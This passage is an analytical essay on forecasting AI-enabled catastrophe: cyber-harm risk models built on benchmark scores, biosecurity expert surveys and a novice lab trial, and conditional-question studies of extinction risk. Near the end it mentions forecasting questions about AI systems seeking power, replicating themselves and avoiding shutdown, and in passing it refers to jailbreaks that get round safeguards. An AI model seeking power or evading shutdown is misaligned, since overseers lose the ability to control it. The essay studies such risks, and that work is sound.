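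Using the same figures, suppose the forecaster expected AI to reach both ceilings in 2028, with losses of $200 million a year until then, but AI reaches them in 2026. The expected losses for 2026 and 2027 each rise by $400 million. The estimates for 2028 and later stay the same because the loss at a given score doesn't depend on when AI reaches it.

### After an indicator runs out

A perfect score on a benchmark shows only that an AI system is at least as capable as the hardest tasks require. *Section 3*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Mythos Preview, gives both that system and Opus 4.6 a perfect score on Cybench. On CyberGym, a harder test that involves reproducing known flaws in real software, Mythos Preview scored 83% and Opus 4.6 scored 67%. Entering either system's Cybench score into SaferAI's models would give the same estimated loss, even though Mythos Preview is clearly the better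 hacker.

Once AI systems reach a benchmark's ceiling, the estimate becomes a minimum for what attackers could do with AI, if the risk models' other assumptions hold, and the next surprise in capability won't change it. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) examines a dispute that arose in this way. Sceptics had pointed out that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI found that benchmarks near their ceiling had hidden a real gap between AI systems, which newer benchmarks revealed.

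Extending the experts' estimates beyond the hardest task would be little better than a guess. Nobody asked them about anything harder, and they didn't expect harm to rise smoothly with ability. For some steps, they predicted almost no effect from the easier tasks and then a sharp increase.

Harder benchmarks include CyberBench and a set of 95 narrow tasks from the UK AI Security Institute. Mythos Preview passed 68.6% of the expert-level tasks in the Institute's set, according to a bulletin from the Bank for International Settlements (BIS). The best CyberBench score in early November 2026 was about 80%, according to Vals AI. But models may soon saturate these benchmarks too. Axios' *AI's hacking skills are outgrowing existing tests* (2026) quotes a warning from Stanford's AI Index that tests meant to be challenging for years "are saturated in months".

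Time horizons don't solve the problem if the test tasks are too short. The UK institute estimated in November 2025 that the horizon in cybersecurity was doubling about every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack simulations* reports that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Nobody could say how far they exceeded it, because both models reached the limits of the test.

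A new benchmark also needs a new set of expert estimates, because the existing ones refer to particular Cybench and BountyBench tasks. If human experts take months to produce them, the benchmark may be nearly saturated by the time they finish. Simulated experts are much faster, but their estimates were far lower than those of human experts in the only scenario that allowed a comparison.

In the discussion of SaferAI's post *Quantitative AI risk assessment*, one of the project's modellers said that relying on two benchmarks was probably the main limitation. The modeller also doubted that Mythos Preview's benchmark scores are very informative about its potential impact. SaferAI is working to add evidence from simulated networks and from transcripts of what AI systems do during tests. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* recommends including active defenders in tests,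 because even simulated networks may soon be too easy without them.

Actual losses could also provide evidence. In their paper on the general method, Murray and colleagues point out that if a model predicts a tenfold increase in damage and yearly figures show no effect, its builders know they need to review it. A vague prediction of "significant" harm lacks this advantage. But if losses were lower than predicted, that wouldn't show which assumption was wrong, and two of the assumptions about attackers and defenders are almost certainly too pessimistic.

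### Access, defence and attacks without precedent

The models assume that every attacker in a scenario has unrestricted access to the AI system and makes full use of it. Murray and colleagues considered this reasonable in 2025 because determined attackers could usually get around safeguards, but they suggest adding a factor for access as safeguards improve. In the earlier example, full access at both ceilings raises the loss from $100 million to $600 million. If only a fifth of the attackers had access, and that fifth were otherwise typical, the loss would be $200 million.

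The models also hold defences fixed, on the grounds that attackers adopt AI faster than defenders do. In the ransomware example, adding 10 percentage points to the chance of success at each of the five steps raised the chance of completing all five from 11% to 23%. If better defence cancelled half the gain at each step, the overall chance would rise only to 16%.

In BountyBench, the agent that found 12.5% of the flaws could repair 90% of them when asked to fix a specific one. Repairing a known flaw is easier than finding an unknown one, and a company still has to install the repair. Such an agent could still help defenders a lot, but the harm models include only its score for finding flaws.

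*Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) presents a later model of cyber harm that also assumes AI gives defenders no extra help. The paper therefore treats the model's result as an upper bound. It argues that the overestimate is mostly in common, low-skill attacks, where defenders already use AI well, and is smallest for elite attackers, who could do the most damage. This argument is based on the modellers' judgment, not measurements.

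When a benchmark doesn't measure the skill that a step needs, the experts have to guess how closely the benchmark relates to that skill. The human experts disagreed strongly about whether an AI system that is good at hacking would also be better at getting victims to pay. Some argued that the link between such skills has weakened because developers now train AI more heavily on technical tasks. If they are right, a surprising Cybench score should change the estimates for the technical steps but barely change the estimate for the payment step.

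The method has most trouble with attacks that have never happened. Multiplying a baseline of zero attackers always gives zero loss, so the modellers would have to estimate an absolute number with no history to guide them. An attack based on a newly discovered weakness in cryptography, like those announced in December 2026, could be one such case. The experts' ranges also describe uncertainty about average losses, which makes it easy to underestimate rare and extremely expensive attacks. Both problems matter more for estimates of catastrophe than for estimates of ordinary crime.

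Murray and colleagues advise against using the exact numbers for decisions and consider the results more suitable for comparisons, such as which attacks defenders should prioritise. Comparisons are more reliable when the same error affects both sides equally, but the simulated experts' errors were much larger for quantities than for probabilities. A comparison between a scenario where AI mainly adds attackers and one where it mainly raises their chance of success could therefore rank the two in the wrong order.

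## What biosecurity forecasters did when the evidence arrived

Experts can say in advance how much an AI result would change their estimate of harm, as SaferAI's experts did for cybercrime. Two surveys about biological risk come close to testing whether experts then change their estimates. In one, forecasters said how much a particular AI result would raise their estimate, and that result arrived within months. In the other, forecasters gave an estimate, learned the result of a laboratory trial, which surprised most of them, and then gave the estimate again.

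### A fivefold increase, stated in advance

Between December 2024 and February 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 superforecasters to estimate the chance that a human-caused epidemic would kill more than 100,000 people in 2028, and how that chance would change under 13 scenarios about what AI could do. *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports that the median expert put the baseline chance at 0.3%, rising to 1.5% if AI matched the best of five teams of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks people to work out what has gone wrong in virology experiments. The superforecasters' answers were similar.

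Most respondents thought AI wouldn't match a top team of virologists on the test until after 2030. *Forecasting LLM-Enabled Biorisk and the Efficacy of Safeguards* explains that their answers prompted the researchers to measure how well teams of virologists do on it. The results showed that OpenAI's o3 model already matched the top team in April 2025. TIME reported this in July under the headline "Today's AI Could Make Pandemics 5 Times More Likely, Experts Predict". The headline is accurate only if the experts revised their estimates as they had said they would.

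The institute also asked how safeguards would affect the risk. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, the median expert put the yearly risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if AI companies also protected their models against jailbreaks (prompts that get around a model's refusals) and the law required companies that make DNA to order to screen customers and orders. By these estimates, the measures would together remove about nine-tenths of the increase. Someone who learns that AI has passed the virology test therefore also needs to know how many of these safeguards exist to update their estimate.

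### Were the numbers consistent?

A forecaster's overall estimate has to be the weighted average of their estimates for the two outcomes:

0.3% = P(pass) × 1.5% + P(no pass) × risk without a pass

The risk without a pass can't be below zero, so the chance of a pass can be at most 0.3/1.5, or 20%. The chance should be lower than that, because people can cause an epidemic without AI. If the risk without a pass is 0.2%, the chance of a pass is about 8%, and if it is 0.25%, the chance is 4%.

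The experts' other answers fit this. In the scenario, AI achieved the result in the first quarter of 2026. Most respondents didn't expect that until after 2030, so they may well have given the scenario less than a 10% chance. By these figures, o3's score was a capability surprise, and it should have raised the median expert's risk estimate to roughly 1.5%, unless they had learned something reassuring in the meantime.

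But the published figures are medians, and like the superforecasters' medians for Carlsmith's premises, they don't have to be consistent with each other the way one person's estimates do. Here are three invented forecasters, each of whom gives consistent answers.

| Forecaster | Chance of a pass | Risk if pass | Risk if no pass | Overall risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | 0.4% | 0.2% | 0.3% |
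| B | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.8% |
| C | 5% | 2% | 0.1% | 0.2% |
| Median | 50% | 1.5% | 0.1% | 0.3% |

The medians for overall risk and for risk after a pass match those in the real survey, but the median chance of a pass is 50%, far above the supposed limit of 20%. Conversely, the experts' medians could look consistent even if many of their individual answers weren't.

The best way to find out whether the experts followed through would be to ask them again. TIME reported that the institute planned to do so and expected it to take months. The institute did not appear to have published a follow-up by December 2026.

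### A trial with real laboratory work

The virology test measures what an AI system knows. In the summer of 2025 Active Site, a nonprofit that measures AI capabilities in biology, tested whether that knowledge helps beginners do laboratory work. It randomly divided 153 people with minimal laboratory experience into two groups (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*). One group could use only the internet, while the other could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without their safety filters.

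Participants worked alone for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The tasks stood in for the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, but used a virus that can't replicate unaided. Staff gave participants goals but no instructions, and the scientists judging the results didn't know which group each sample came from. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* gives the success rates.

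| Task | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Measuring small volumes of liquid | 82% | 78% |
| Growing human cells (core) | 69% | 55% |
| Assembling DNA (core) | 16% | 18% |
| Producing the virus (core) | 18% | 12% |
| Measuring RNA | 10% | 7% |
| All three core tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The last row, the main result, represents 4 of 77 people with AI and 5 of 76 without. One or two more successes could have reversed the order. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 40% and 19%. At the much lower rates they got, the trial had only a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. After the fact, they pooled all the tasks in a statistical model and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62.

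The main result is therefore much better evidence against a large effect than against a modest one. A rough calculation uses the internet-only success rate that best fits the data under each hypothesis. By this calculation, the result is about 2.6 times as probable if AI makes no difference as it is if AI doubles the success rate, and about 39 times as probable as it is if AI increases the rate fivefold.

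Hong and colleagues suggest several reasons why models that outscore virologists helped so little. Beginners may not recognise a wrong answer or know what to ask next. Some skills, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, may be easier to learn from a demonstration, and both groups rated YouTube more helpful than any single AI model. Participants who used AI more did no better at growing cells than those who used it less.

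### Estimates before and after the trial

Before the trial's results were known, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists what they expected from it. They report the answers in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

| Success at all three core tasks | Internet and AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Median virologist | 40% | 30% |
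| Median superforecaster | 16% | 8% |
| Median of all respondents | 27% | 12% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

The virologists' forecasts were the least accurate, but there were only 17 virologists. They may have forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. The superforecasters were the most accurate here, although they had been less accurate than experts about AI benchmarks in the 2022 tournament.

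Parry and colleagues also asked respondents to estimate the chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that kills at least 100,000 people or does $1 trillion of damage. The median estimate was 0.3%. Three months later they told respondents the trial's results and asked again, and 65 of the 77 answered. Twenty-six lowered their estimate, 30 left it unchanged and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%. Among the 15 people whose forecasts of the trial had been most accurate, it fell from 0.18% to 0.10%.

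The overall fall may have been reasonable, though it looks small after such a large miss. The outbreak question covers laboratory accidents as well as deliberate attacks, and skilled scientists as well as beginners. If a respondent thought that beginners with AI help accounted for 0.1 of the 0.3 percentage points, even proof that AI was useless to beginners could lower the estimate only to 0.2%. The trial also provided little evidence about 2028's models, which will be about three years newer.

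The respondents' answers to hypothetical questions suggest a stronger link between the trial and the risk. Parry and colleagues asked them to imagine that the trial was repeated in 2026 with newer models. Their median estimate of the risk was 0.3% if 5% of the AI group succeeded, 0.7% if 25% of the AI group and 5% of the internet-only group succeeded, and 1.3% if half the participants succeeded. By those figures, the median respondent, who expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in 2025, should have started with a risk estimate of about 0.7%, but started at 0.3%.

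These are medians too, so the mismatch doesn't prove that anyone was inconsistent. It does suggest that many respondents didn't base their outbreak estimate on what they expected AI to do for beginners. When a question drew their attention to the connection, they gave it more weight than they had in their overall estimate.

### Why the estimate was still 0.3%

Parry and colleagues ran their first survey after o3 had matched the virologists, and their experts initially put the risk at 0.3%. The earlier experts, surveyed before anyone knew o3's score, had started at the same figure but said that such a result would raise the risk to 1.5%. If they had been right, one would expect the new group to start near 1.5%.

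The definitions can't explain this. Adding outbreaks that do $1 trillion of damage makes the event broader, which should have raised the estimate.

The two surveys had different respondents, which could matter a great deal because opinions vary so widely. The middle half of the answers in the later survey ran from 0.005% to 1%, a two-hundredfold range. But the change in respondents could hide a fivefold increase only if the later group's estimate before o3's score would have been about 0.06%, and other answers make so large a difference in outlook less likely. The earlier experts put the risk at 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus, and the later group put it at 1.3% if half of the trial's participants succeeded at the core tasks. The conditions aren't identical, but the two groups seem to have had similar views about the danger of widespread practical skill.

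They may have disagreed about how much a written test reveals about that skill. The earlier experts estimated a higher risk if AI matched virologists on the test (1.5%) than if half of non-experts could make influenza (1.25%). That ordering is hard to defend, since being able to make a virus is much closer to causing an outbreak than being able to answer questions about viruses. The gap is small and could be noise, but even if the two figures were equal, the experts would be treating a good test score as being as alarming as the skill itself.

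Doubt about the test can't be the whole explanation. The later group expected AI to raise beginners' success rate from 12% to 27%, so they thought it would help in the laboratory. Safeguards may explain some of the gap, because AI companies had begun to add filters against biological misuse. But to bring 1.5% back to 0.3%, the safeguards would have had to be more effective than the full package the earlier experts considered.

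The remaining explanation is that forecasters did not follow through on the updates they had predicted. When a question describes an alarming capability and asks for a new estimate, people may feel that they ought to give a noticeably higher number. The same capability may affect their estimates less when it arrives as one news item among many, in a world that otherwise looks much the same. The later group's hypothetical answers fit this pattern. The most likely explanation is a mixture of doubt about the test and overstated updates, but only new estimates from the original experts could show how much each contributed.

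### How far each indicator is from harm

The virology test and the trial are indicators of biological risk, but several steps separate a test score from an epidemic. The AI system has to give good advice, a beginner has to turn the advice into a working virus, someone with that ability has to want to use it and must avoid being stopped, and the virus has to spread. The test gives evidence about the first step, and the trial about the first two.

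*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) shows where a laboratory result would enter the risk calculation. Its model multiplies six parameters: the number of people with a given background, the share who could make a virus, the share whom the authorities would catch or stop, the share who would try, the chance that an attack starts an epidemic, and the deaths that would follow. In the main scenario, AI enables an additional 10% of science graduates to make a virus as complex as influenza and also helps with planning an attack. The yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker rises from 0.15% to about 1%. Reviewers' median estimates were 0.1% and 0.6%.

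In this model, the number of people able to make a virus rises about elevenfold, but the risk rises only about sevenfold. Most of the newly capable people have little laboratory training, and Righetti assumes that such people are less likely to try than trained biologists are. A laboratory trial could help estimate how many people have the ability, but it can't measure how many would use it.

An invented example shows why distance should affect how much a forecaster updates. Suppose a forecaster gives a 10% chance that AI greatly helps beginners in the laboratory, and puts the yearly risk at 1.2% if it does and 0.2% if it doesn't. The forecaster's overall estimate is then 0.3%. The table shows how likely the forecaster thinks each piece of evidence is in either case, and the risk after seeing that evidence alone.

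| Evidence | If AI greatly helps | If it doesn't | New risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI passes the written test | 90% | 45% | 0.38% |
| AI fails the written test | 10% | 55% | 0.22% |
| Trial finds a large benefit | 60% | 3% | 0.89% |
| Trial finds no clear benefit | 40% | 97% | 0.24% |

Passing the written test raises the risk estimate only a little, because an AI system could know a lot of virology and still be of little use to a beginner. A trial that finds a large benefit raises it much more, because that result would be very unlikely if the benefit weren't real. Finding no clear benefit is weaker evidence, because a trial of this size often misses real effects. If AI passes the test and the trial then finds no clear benefit, the forecaster's estimate rises from 0.3% to 0.38%, then falls to 0.28%.

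A failed test would also have changed the odds more than a pass. Luca Righetti, who also worked on the trial, makes a related point in an article for METR (2026). AI companies could use biology benchmarks to help rule out danger as long as their models did worse than experts. Models now outperform experts on most of these benchmarks, so the scores no longer help rule out danger, and a high score alone doesn't establish that the danger is real.

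The trial, which is the closer indicator, cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year. AI companies released four new frontier models while it was running. Researchers can run a benchmark on each new model within days, so forecasters often have to choose between recent evidence about a distant step and older evidence about a closer one. Righetti suggests running trials regularly, perhaps twice a year, and using them to check what the benchmark scores mean.

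### Evidence from 2026

Later work has made the trial less reassuring. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined participants' notebooks and their conversations with the AI models. In the DNA task, participants had to choose the right pieces and a suitable method before starting the laboratory work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials. Only 12 of them completed the task, which suggested that most had failed in the laboratory work. But many had requested several pieces and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had used both the right pieces and the right method in their last attempt, so up to 41% of those who could have succeeded did.

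The AI models of mid-2025 often gave wrong advice at this stage, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make those mistakes. If all 60 people who requested materials had started with a correct plan and succeeded at the same 41% rate, about 25 would have completed the task instead of 12. That estimate is probably too high, because the people who planned correctly may also have been better in the laboratory. Even if better advice doubled the rate of success at all three core tasks, it would reach only about 10%. That is above the 7% that the respondents expected from a repeat in 2026, but well short of the 25% that would bring the estimate of Parry's median respondent to 0.7%.

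AI already helps beginners much more with biology tasks done on a computer than with laboratory work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, a 2026 study, found that beginners with AI were about four times as accurate as those without it. Scale AI, which ran the study with SecureBio and university researchers, reports that beginners with AI also beat trained experts on several benchmarks. The laboratory trial's pooled estimate was only 1.4. We would expect this difference if practical work is a separate obstacle, though the studies used different tasks and models.

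Researchers disagree about how much protection that obstacle provides. Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* that the simplest route to biological misuse needs only basic laboratory skills, so people who work on biosecurity shouldn't rely on attackers' inexperience. Repeating the trial with 2026 models would help settle the question, but nobody appears to have published such a repeat.

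In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked another panel about catastrophes of any kind in which AI directly causes the deaths of more than 10% of humanity. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports that the median expert put the chance by 2100 at 2% if AI progress is slow and 10% if it is rapid by 2030, another fivefold difference. But the condition for the higher estimate is much harder to meet than a score on a virology test, because AI must match or surpass the best humans at physical tasks as well as cognitive ones. Strong results on written tests wouldn't be enough to meet it.

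## Fixing the size of an update before the result is known

The biosecurity forecasters stated in advance how much an AI result would raise their estimate, but they seem not to have raised it by that much afterward. Stating an update in advance is still useful because a forecaster can check whether it is consistent with their current estimate, and often it is not.

### The averaging rule

A forecaster's estimate today has to equal the average of the estimates they might hold tomorrow, weighted by the chance of each:

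risk today = P(event) × risk if it happens + P(no event) × risk if it doesn't

Someone who expects, on average, to be more worried tomorrow already has a reason to be more worried today.

In a 2023 essay, Joe Carlsmith used this rule to work out how far a belief can be expected to move. A probability can't fall below zero. If a belief has a 50% chance of doubling, it must therefore fall all the way to zero in the other half of cases, or the average would be too high. So nobody should give more than a 50% chance that a belief of theirs will later double, or more than a 10% chance that it will rise tenfold. In general:

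chance that a belief rises x-fold ≤ 1/x

These limits are very tight for people with low estimates. The philosopher David Thorstad once put the risk at about one in five million. Someone with that estimate should give at most a 0.01% chance of ever seeing evidence that raises it above 0.2%. The limits are just as tight for people who are almost certain of catastrophe. Someone at 99.99% should give less than a 1% chance of ever dropping to 99%.

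A forecaster can also use the rule to work out what an expected event implies about their current estimate. If they think the next generation of AI is more likely than not to be very impressive, and that seeing it would raise their estimate to 1%, their estimate should already be 0.5% or higher.

Estimates that swing back and forth are suspect too. Someone whose estimate is 20% should think there is at most a two-thirds chance that it will later reach 30%, and at most a seven-eighths chance that it will then return to 20%, so the chance of ten such round trips is less than 0.5%. A forecaster whose estimate moves up and down like this with every month's news is probably reacting to mood or to the last argument they read.

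### When a foreseeable rise in worry is an error

A consistent forecaster can sometimes predict the direction of their next update. Suppose someone is 99% sure who won an election and is about to open a newspaper that reports the result. They have a 99% chance of becoming slightly more confident and a 1% chance of becoming much less confident, so the average change is still zero.

Carlsmith gives an example, which he credits to Katja Grace, of a passenger in a boat on a river. The passenger thinks there is an 80% chance of a waterfall two miles ahead and a 10% chance that such a waterfall would be big enough to kill them, so their risk of death is 8%. If there is no waterfall, a sign after one mile will say so. The passenger should therefore expect an 80% chance of seeing no sign and becoming more worried, even though they will probably survive.

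Carlsmith originally gave a 65% chance that systems of the dangerous kind would become feasible by 2070, and a 35% chance that they wouldn't. Learning that they had would raise his risk estimate from 5.1% to 7.9%, and learning that they hadn't would lower it to zero. He could therefore think he would probably become more worried, without having made any mistake.

But the passenger's risk can rise only from 8% to 10% when no sign appears. If they see no sign and jump to 50%, either they have learned something else or their earlier numbers were wrong. Carlsmith thinks wrong earlier numbers are common with AI, because people form their estimates while the danger is still abstract. Suppose someone gives an 80% chance that a future model will be frighteningly capable. They put the risk of catastrophe at 20% if it is and 10% if it isn't, which averages to 18%. When the model arrives, as they expected,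 they find it so alarming that they jump to 50%. If 50% is the right response to such a model, their original estimate should have been 42%.

Carlsmith believes he made this mistake himself. His 5% and 65% implied that, if he saw the dangerous systems built, he would put the chance of disaster at only about 8%. On reflection, he expected to be much more frightened than that, and he soon more than doubled his estimate.

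This remedy depends on the later reaction being the better one. Someone with a fear of flying knows they will feel sure of a crash once on board, but they shouldn't raise their estimate now to match. Carlsmith tends to trust his future self about AI because he will have seen more of it by then.

He also argues that evidence usually moves people towards the truth, so someone who thinks catastrophe is unlikely should normally expect to worry less as the years pass. If they worry more each year, they should check whether their view is like the boat passenger's, with a small risk that depends on something likely. If it isn't, their estimate was probably too low and they should correct it, because keeping an old number to look consistent would be a worse mistake than the original one.

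### Writing the update down

The rule can be turned into a short procedure.

1. Define an event with a deadline and a way to settle it, and write down its probability.
2. Write down the risk of catastrophe if the event happens and if it doesn't.
3. Check that the weighted average equals today's estimate. If it doesn't, change whichever number is hardest to defend.
4. When the result comes, adopt the number written for it.

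In the worked network, for example, the forecaster estimated the risk at 3.68% and gave the early mathematics milestone a 15.5% chance. The risk was 7.15% if AI reached the milestone and 3.04% if the deadline passed without it. Weighted by their probabilities, these average to 3.68%, as they should, because the current estimate must equal the expected future one. The forecaster has a 15.5% chance of moving up by 3.47 percentage points and an 84.5% chance of moving down by 0.64, so the expected size of the change, ignoring its direction, is about 1.1 points. Someone who regularly moves by much more than they expected is overreacting or started with bad numbers.

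A forecaster can also supply two of the conditional numbers and calculate the third:

risk if no event = (risk today − P(event) × risk if event) / P(no event)

If the risk today is 20%, and an event with a 35% chance of happening would raise it to 28%, then the risk if the event doesn't happen is 15.7%. If this last figure comes out negative, the other three are inconsistent.

The fourth step needs some flexibility, because events have details that the question left out. In the network, for example, the right number depended on whether the developers had used a narrow technique. A forecaster who can foresee such a detail should write down a number for each possibility. If they later depart from the written number, they should at least be able to name the detail that justifies the change.

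### Finding questions worth asking

This procedure takes effort, and most AI news doesn't justify it. In *Conditional Trees*, McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues (2024) looked for events that would. They interviewed 21 experts on AI or existential risk and three superforecasters. Each described events, at least 10% likely, that would greatly change their estimate of the chance that AI causes human extinction by 2100. The researchers turned the answers into 75 forecasting questions. Eight superforecasters gave quick forecasts on all 75 and careful ones on a shortlist, and 11 experts answered parts of the shortlist.

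The score for each question is its value of information, which measures how far a forecaster expects the answer to move them. If c is the event, the formula is:

value = P(c) × D(risk if c, risk today) + P(not c) × D(risk if not c, risk today)

D(p, q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q))

D, known as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero if the estimate stays the same and grows as the estimate moves further. An event scores well only if it is reasonably likely and would change the forecaster's mind. McCaslin and colleagues divided each score by the highest possible score, which is that of learning for certain whether AI will cause extinction. This makes scores comparable between people with very different estimates. On this scale, the milestone in the worked network scores about 1.6%, even though reaching it would nearly double the forecaster's estimate.

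| Event, and the year by which it would happen | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills over a million people and the response is ineffective (2050) | 6.3% | Not asked |
| AI systems cut many people off from money, voting, travel or the internet (2030) | 3.6% | 1.3% |
| Revenue from deep learning doubles every two years (2030) | 1.7% | 0.6% |
| Developers shut down an expensive AI system because it sought power (2050) | 1.6% | 3.0% |
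| Experts consider extinction-level pathogens feasible (2030) | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| AI spending is high and safety indicators are poor (2070) | 0.5% | 10.2% |
| No AI system is both generally capable and apparently aligned (2070) | 0.4% | 14.7% |
| Machines match human intelligence (2040) | 0.1% | 4.2% |
| AI buys goods and services by itself on a large scale (2030) | 0.02% | 1.0% |

The superforecasters learned most from questions about concrete harm, while the experts learned most from questions about alignment and also gave some weight to advanced capabilities. The experts' most informative questions were about distant years. Questions about 2050 to 2070 averaged 5.9%, compared with 0.6% for questions about 2030, so the experts didn't expect news from the next few years to change their estimates much.

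The rankings of individual questions are fragile, since no difference between them was statistically significant. The superforecasters' best question for 2030 owes its score mainly to one person, who gave the event a 0.5% chance but would have raised their risk estimate from 0.1% to 10% if it happened. The comparison with existing questions is firmer. For 2030, the interview questions were on average nine times as informative to the superforecasters as popular AI questions from forecasting websites (p = 0.025), though the popular questions weren't written for this purpose.

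A follow-up also shows how the averaging rule can fail in practice. Seven of the superforecasters gave their estimates again in early 2024, while working through combinations of the best questions. Five had not changed their estimates since July 2023, but one had gone from 0.1% to 0.4% and another from 1% to 4.2%. By that rule, in July 2023 each of those two should have given at most a 25% chance to a rise that large. McCaslin and colleagues suggest that the events of those months or the exercise may have caused the changes. If it was the exercise, the two forecasters changed their minds by thinking harder about what they already knew, much as Carlsmith did.

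*Conditional Trees* (Metaculus, 2024) put the extinction question and four of the indicators to users of the Metaculus forecasting website, and also asked for the chance of extinction with and without each indicator. Public answers like these leave a dated record that anyone can later compare with what forecasters do.

### Two groups that could not find a decisive question

Two people who disagree about the risk can look for an event that would narrow their disagreement. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues tried this with 22 people in April and May 2023 and reported the results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a version of which appeared in the journal *Risk Analysis* in 2025. Eleven participants were sceptics, mostly superforecasters, and eleven were experts worried about AI. Over eight weeks, the median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median worried participant spent 31.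 They read, argued online, held video calls in pairs and suggested questions that would mostly be settled by 2030.

The two sides could summarise each other's arguments well, but their estimates hardly changed. The median sceptic's estimate of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 went from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the median worried participant's from 25% to 20%. Three of the six worried participants who lowered their estimates attributed this to news from outside the project about how policymakers and the public had responded to AI.

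The best near-term question was whether METR or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid being shut down in the real world. The median sceptic gave this a 1% chance and would have raised their risk estimate to 1% if it happened. The median worried participant gave it a 25% chance and would have lowered their risk estimate somewhat if it didn't happen. For the median pair of opponents, the answer was expected to narrow the gap between their risk estimates from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5, or by about 5%. Most of that would come from the worried participant lowering their estimate after a negative result.

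Many questions about capabilities and their economic effects barely mattered. Whether AI would write published review articles and hit apps, or whether US economic growth would average 4%, had no value for the median person in either group. Whether AI could reliably write 10,000 lines of bug-free code scored 0.5% with the worried group and zero with the sceptics.

The participants' long-run views help explain this. Both groups already expected AI to surpass people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried. If the later steps stayed the same, becoming certain of this could multiply the risk by only about 1.1, by the same arithmetic that put a ceiling on Carlsmith's estimate. The groups disagreed about those later steps. The median worried participant expected AI to replace humans as the main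 force shaping the future in 2045, while the median sceptic expected this in 2450.

In its summary of the project, the Forecasting Research Institute reasons that if any single question could settle such a large disagreement, the two sides would probably disagree less already. The exception is an event that two people agree would be dangerous to the same degree but disagree about how likely it is, because their risk estimates would converge if it happened. Rosenberg and colleagues looked for such an event and didn't find one.

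For each side, the most informative question before 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds. The sceptics' question was whether superforecasters' median estimate would reach 5%, and the worried participants' question was whether leading alignment researchers would halve theirs. Relying on peers in this way is reasonable if they would change their minds only for good reasons. But if everyone in a group waits for the others to change their minds first, the group might not respond to evidence that should persuade all of them.

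Forecasters also shouldn't use the value of information to decide which events to prepare for. Sceptics gave only a 0.25% chance to two escalating disasters caused by AI before 2030, so the question's value of information was close to zero. But if the disasters happened, the sceptics' estimate of catastrophic risk would rise to 1.3%, about thirteen times its original value. An event with a low score is a poor one to wait for, but it could still be important if it happened.

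### A question that has since come true

One of the 2023 questions was whether, by 2030, AI would be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture or one of the unsolved Hilbert or Millennium Prize problems. The median forecast was 10% among worried participants and 20% among sceptics.

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he and the company's model Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, which is on both Hilbert's list and the Millennium list. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of computer-checkable code and that independent mathematicians verified it the next day. In September, OpenAI had released a solution to another Millennium problem, on the Navier–Stokes equations.

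The question required that prompts to an AI system had identified the key pieces of a solution, and it left a panel to decide whether they had. According to MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026), Alpöge guided the search himself and credits Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument, which seems to meet the condition.

People had stated in advance how much this capability surprise would change their risk estimates, and the change was close to zero. The median sceptic's estimate was 0.12% if AI solved such a problem and 0.10% if it didn't. The worried group's medians were 20% and about 24%, so a solution would, if anything, have slightly reassured them. Few people in either group thought a solution called for a much larger change, though someone who read Euronews' *AI just cracked the biggest maths problem of all time*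 (2026) might feel that it did.

Those answers should not be treated as final, because participants spent ten minutes or less on the question and considered a solution at any time before 2030. A solution more than three years early is stronger evidence of fast progress than one just before the deadline, so a participant could fairly say that the early date changed their estimate. They would then need to explain which later step it affects, such as the time left for safety research, because both groups were already close to certain that powerful AI would arrive this century.

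### Acting without a probability of catastrophe

AI companies also make commitments in advance, promising certain safeguards or other actions once a model reaches a named capability threshold. Nobody has to state a probability of catastrophe, so someone who puts it at 0.12% and someone who puts it at 20% can agree to the same rule. One sceptic in the 2023 project thought that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of most of humanity dying called for the same policies anyway.

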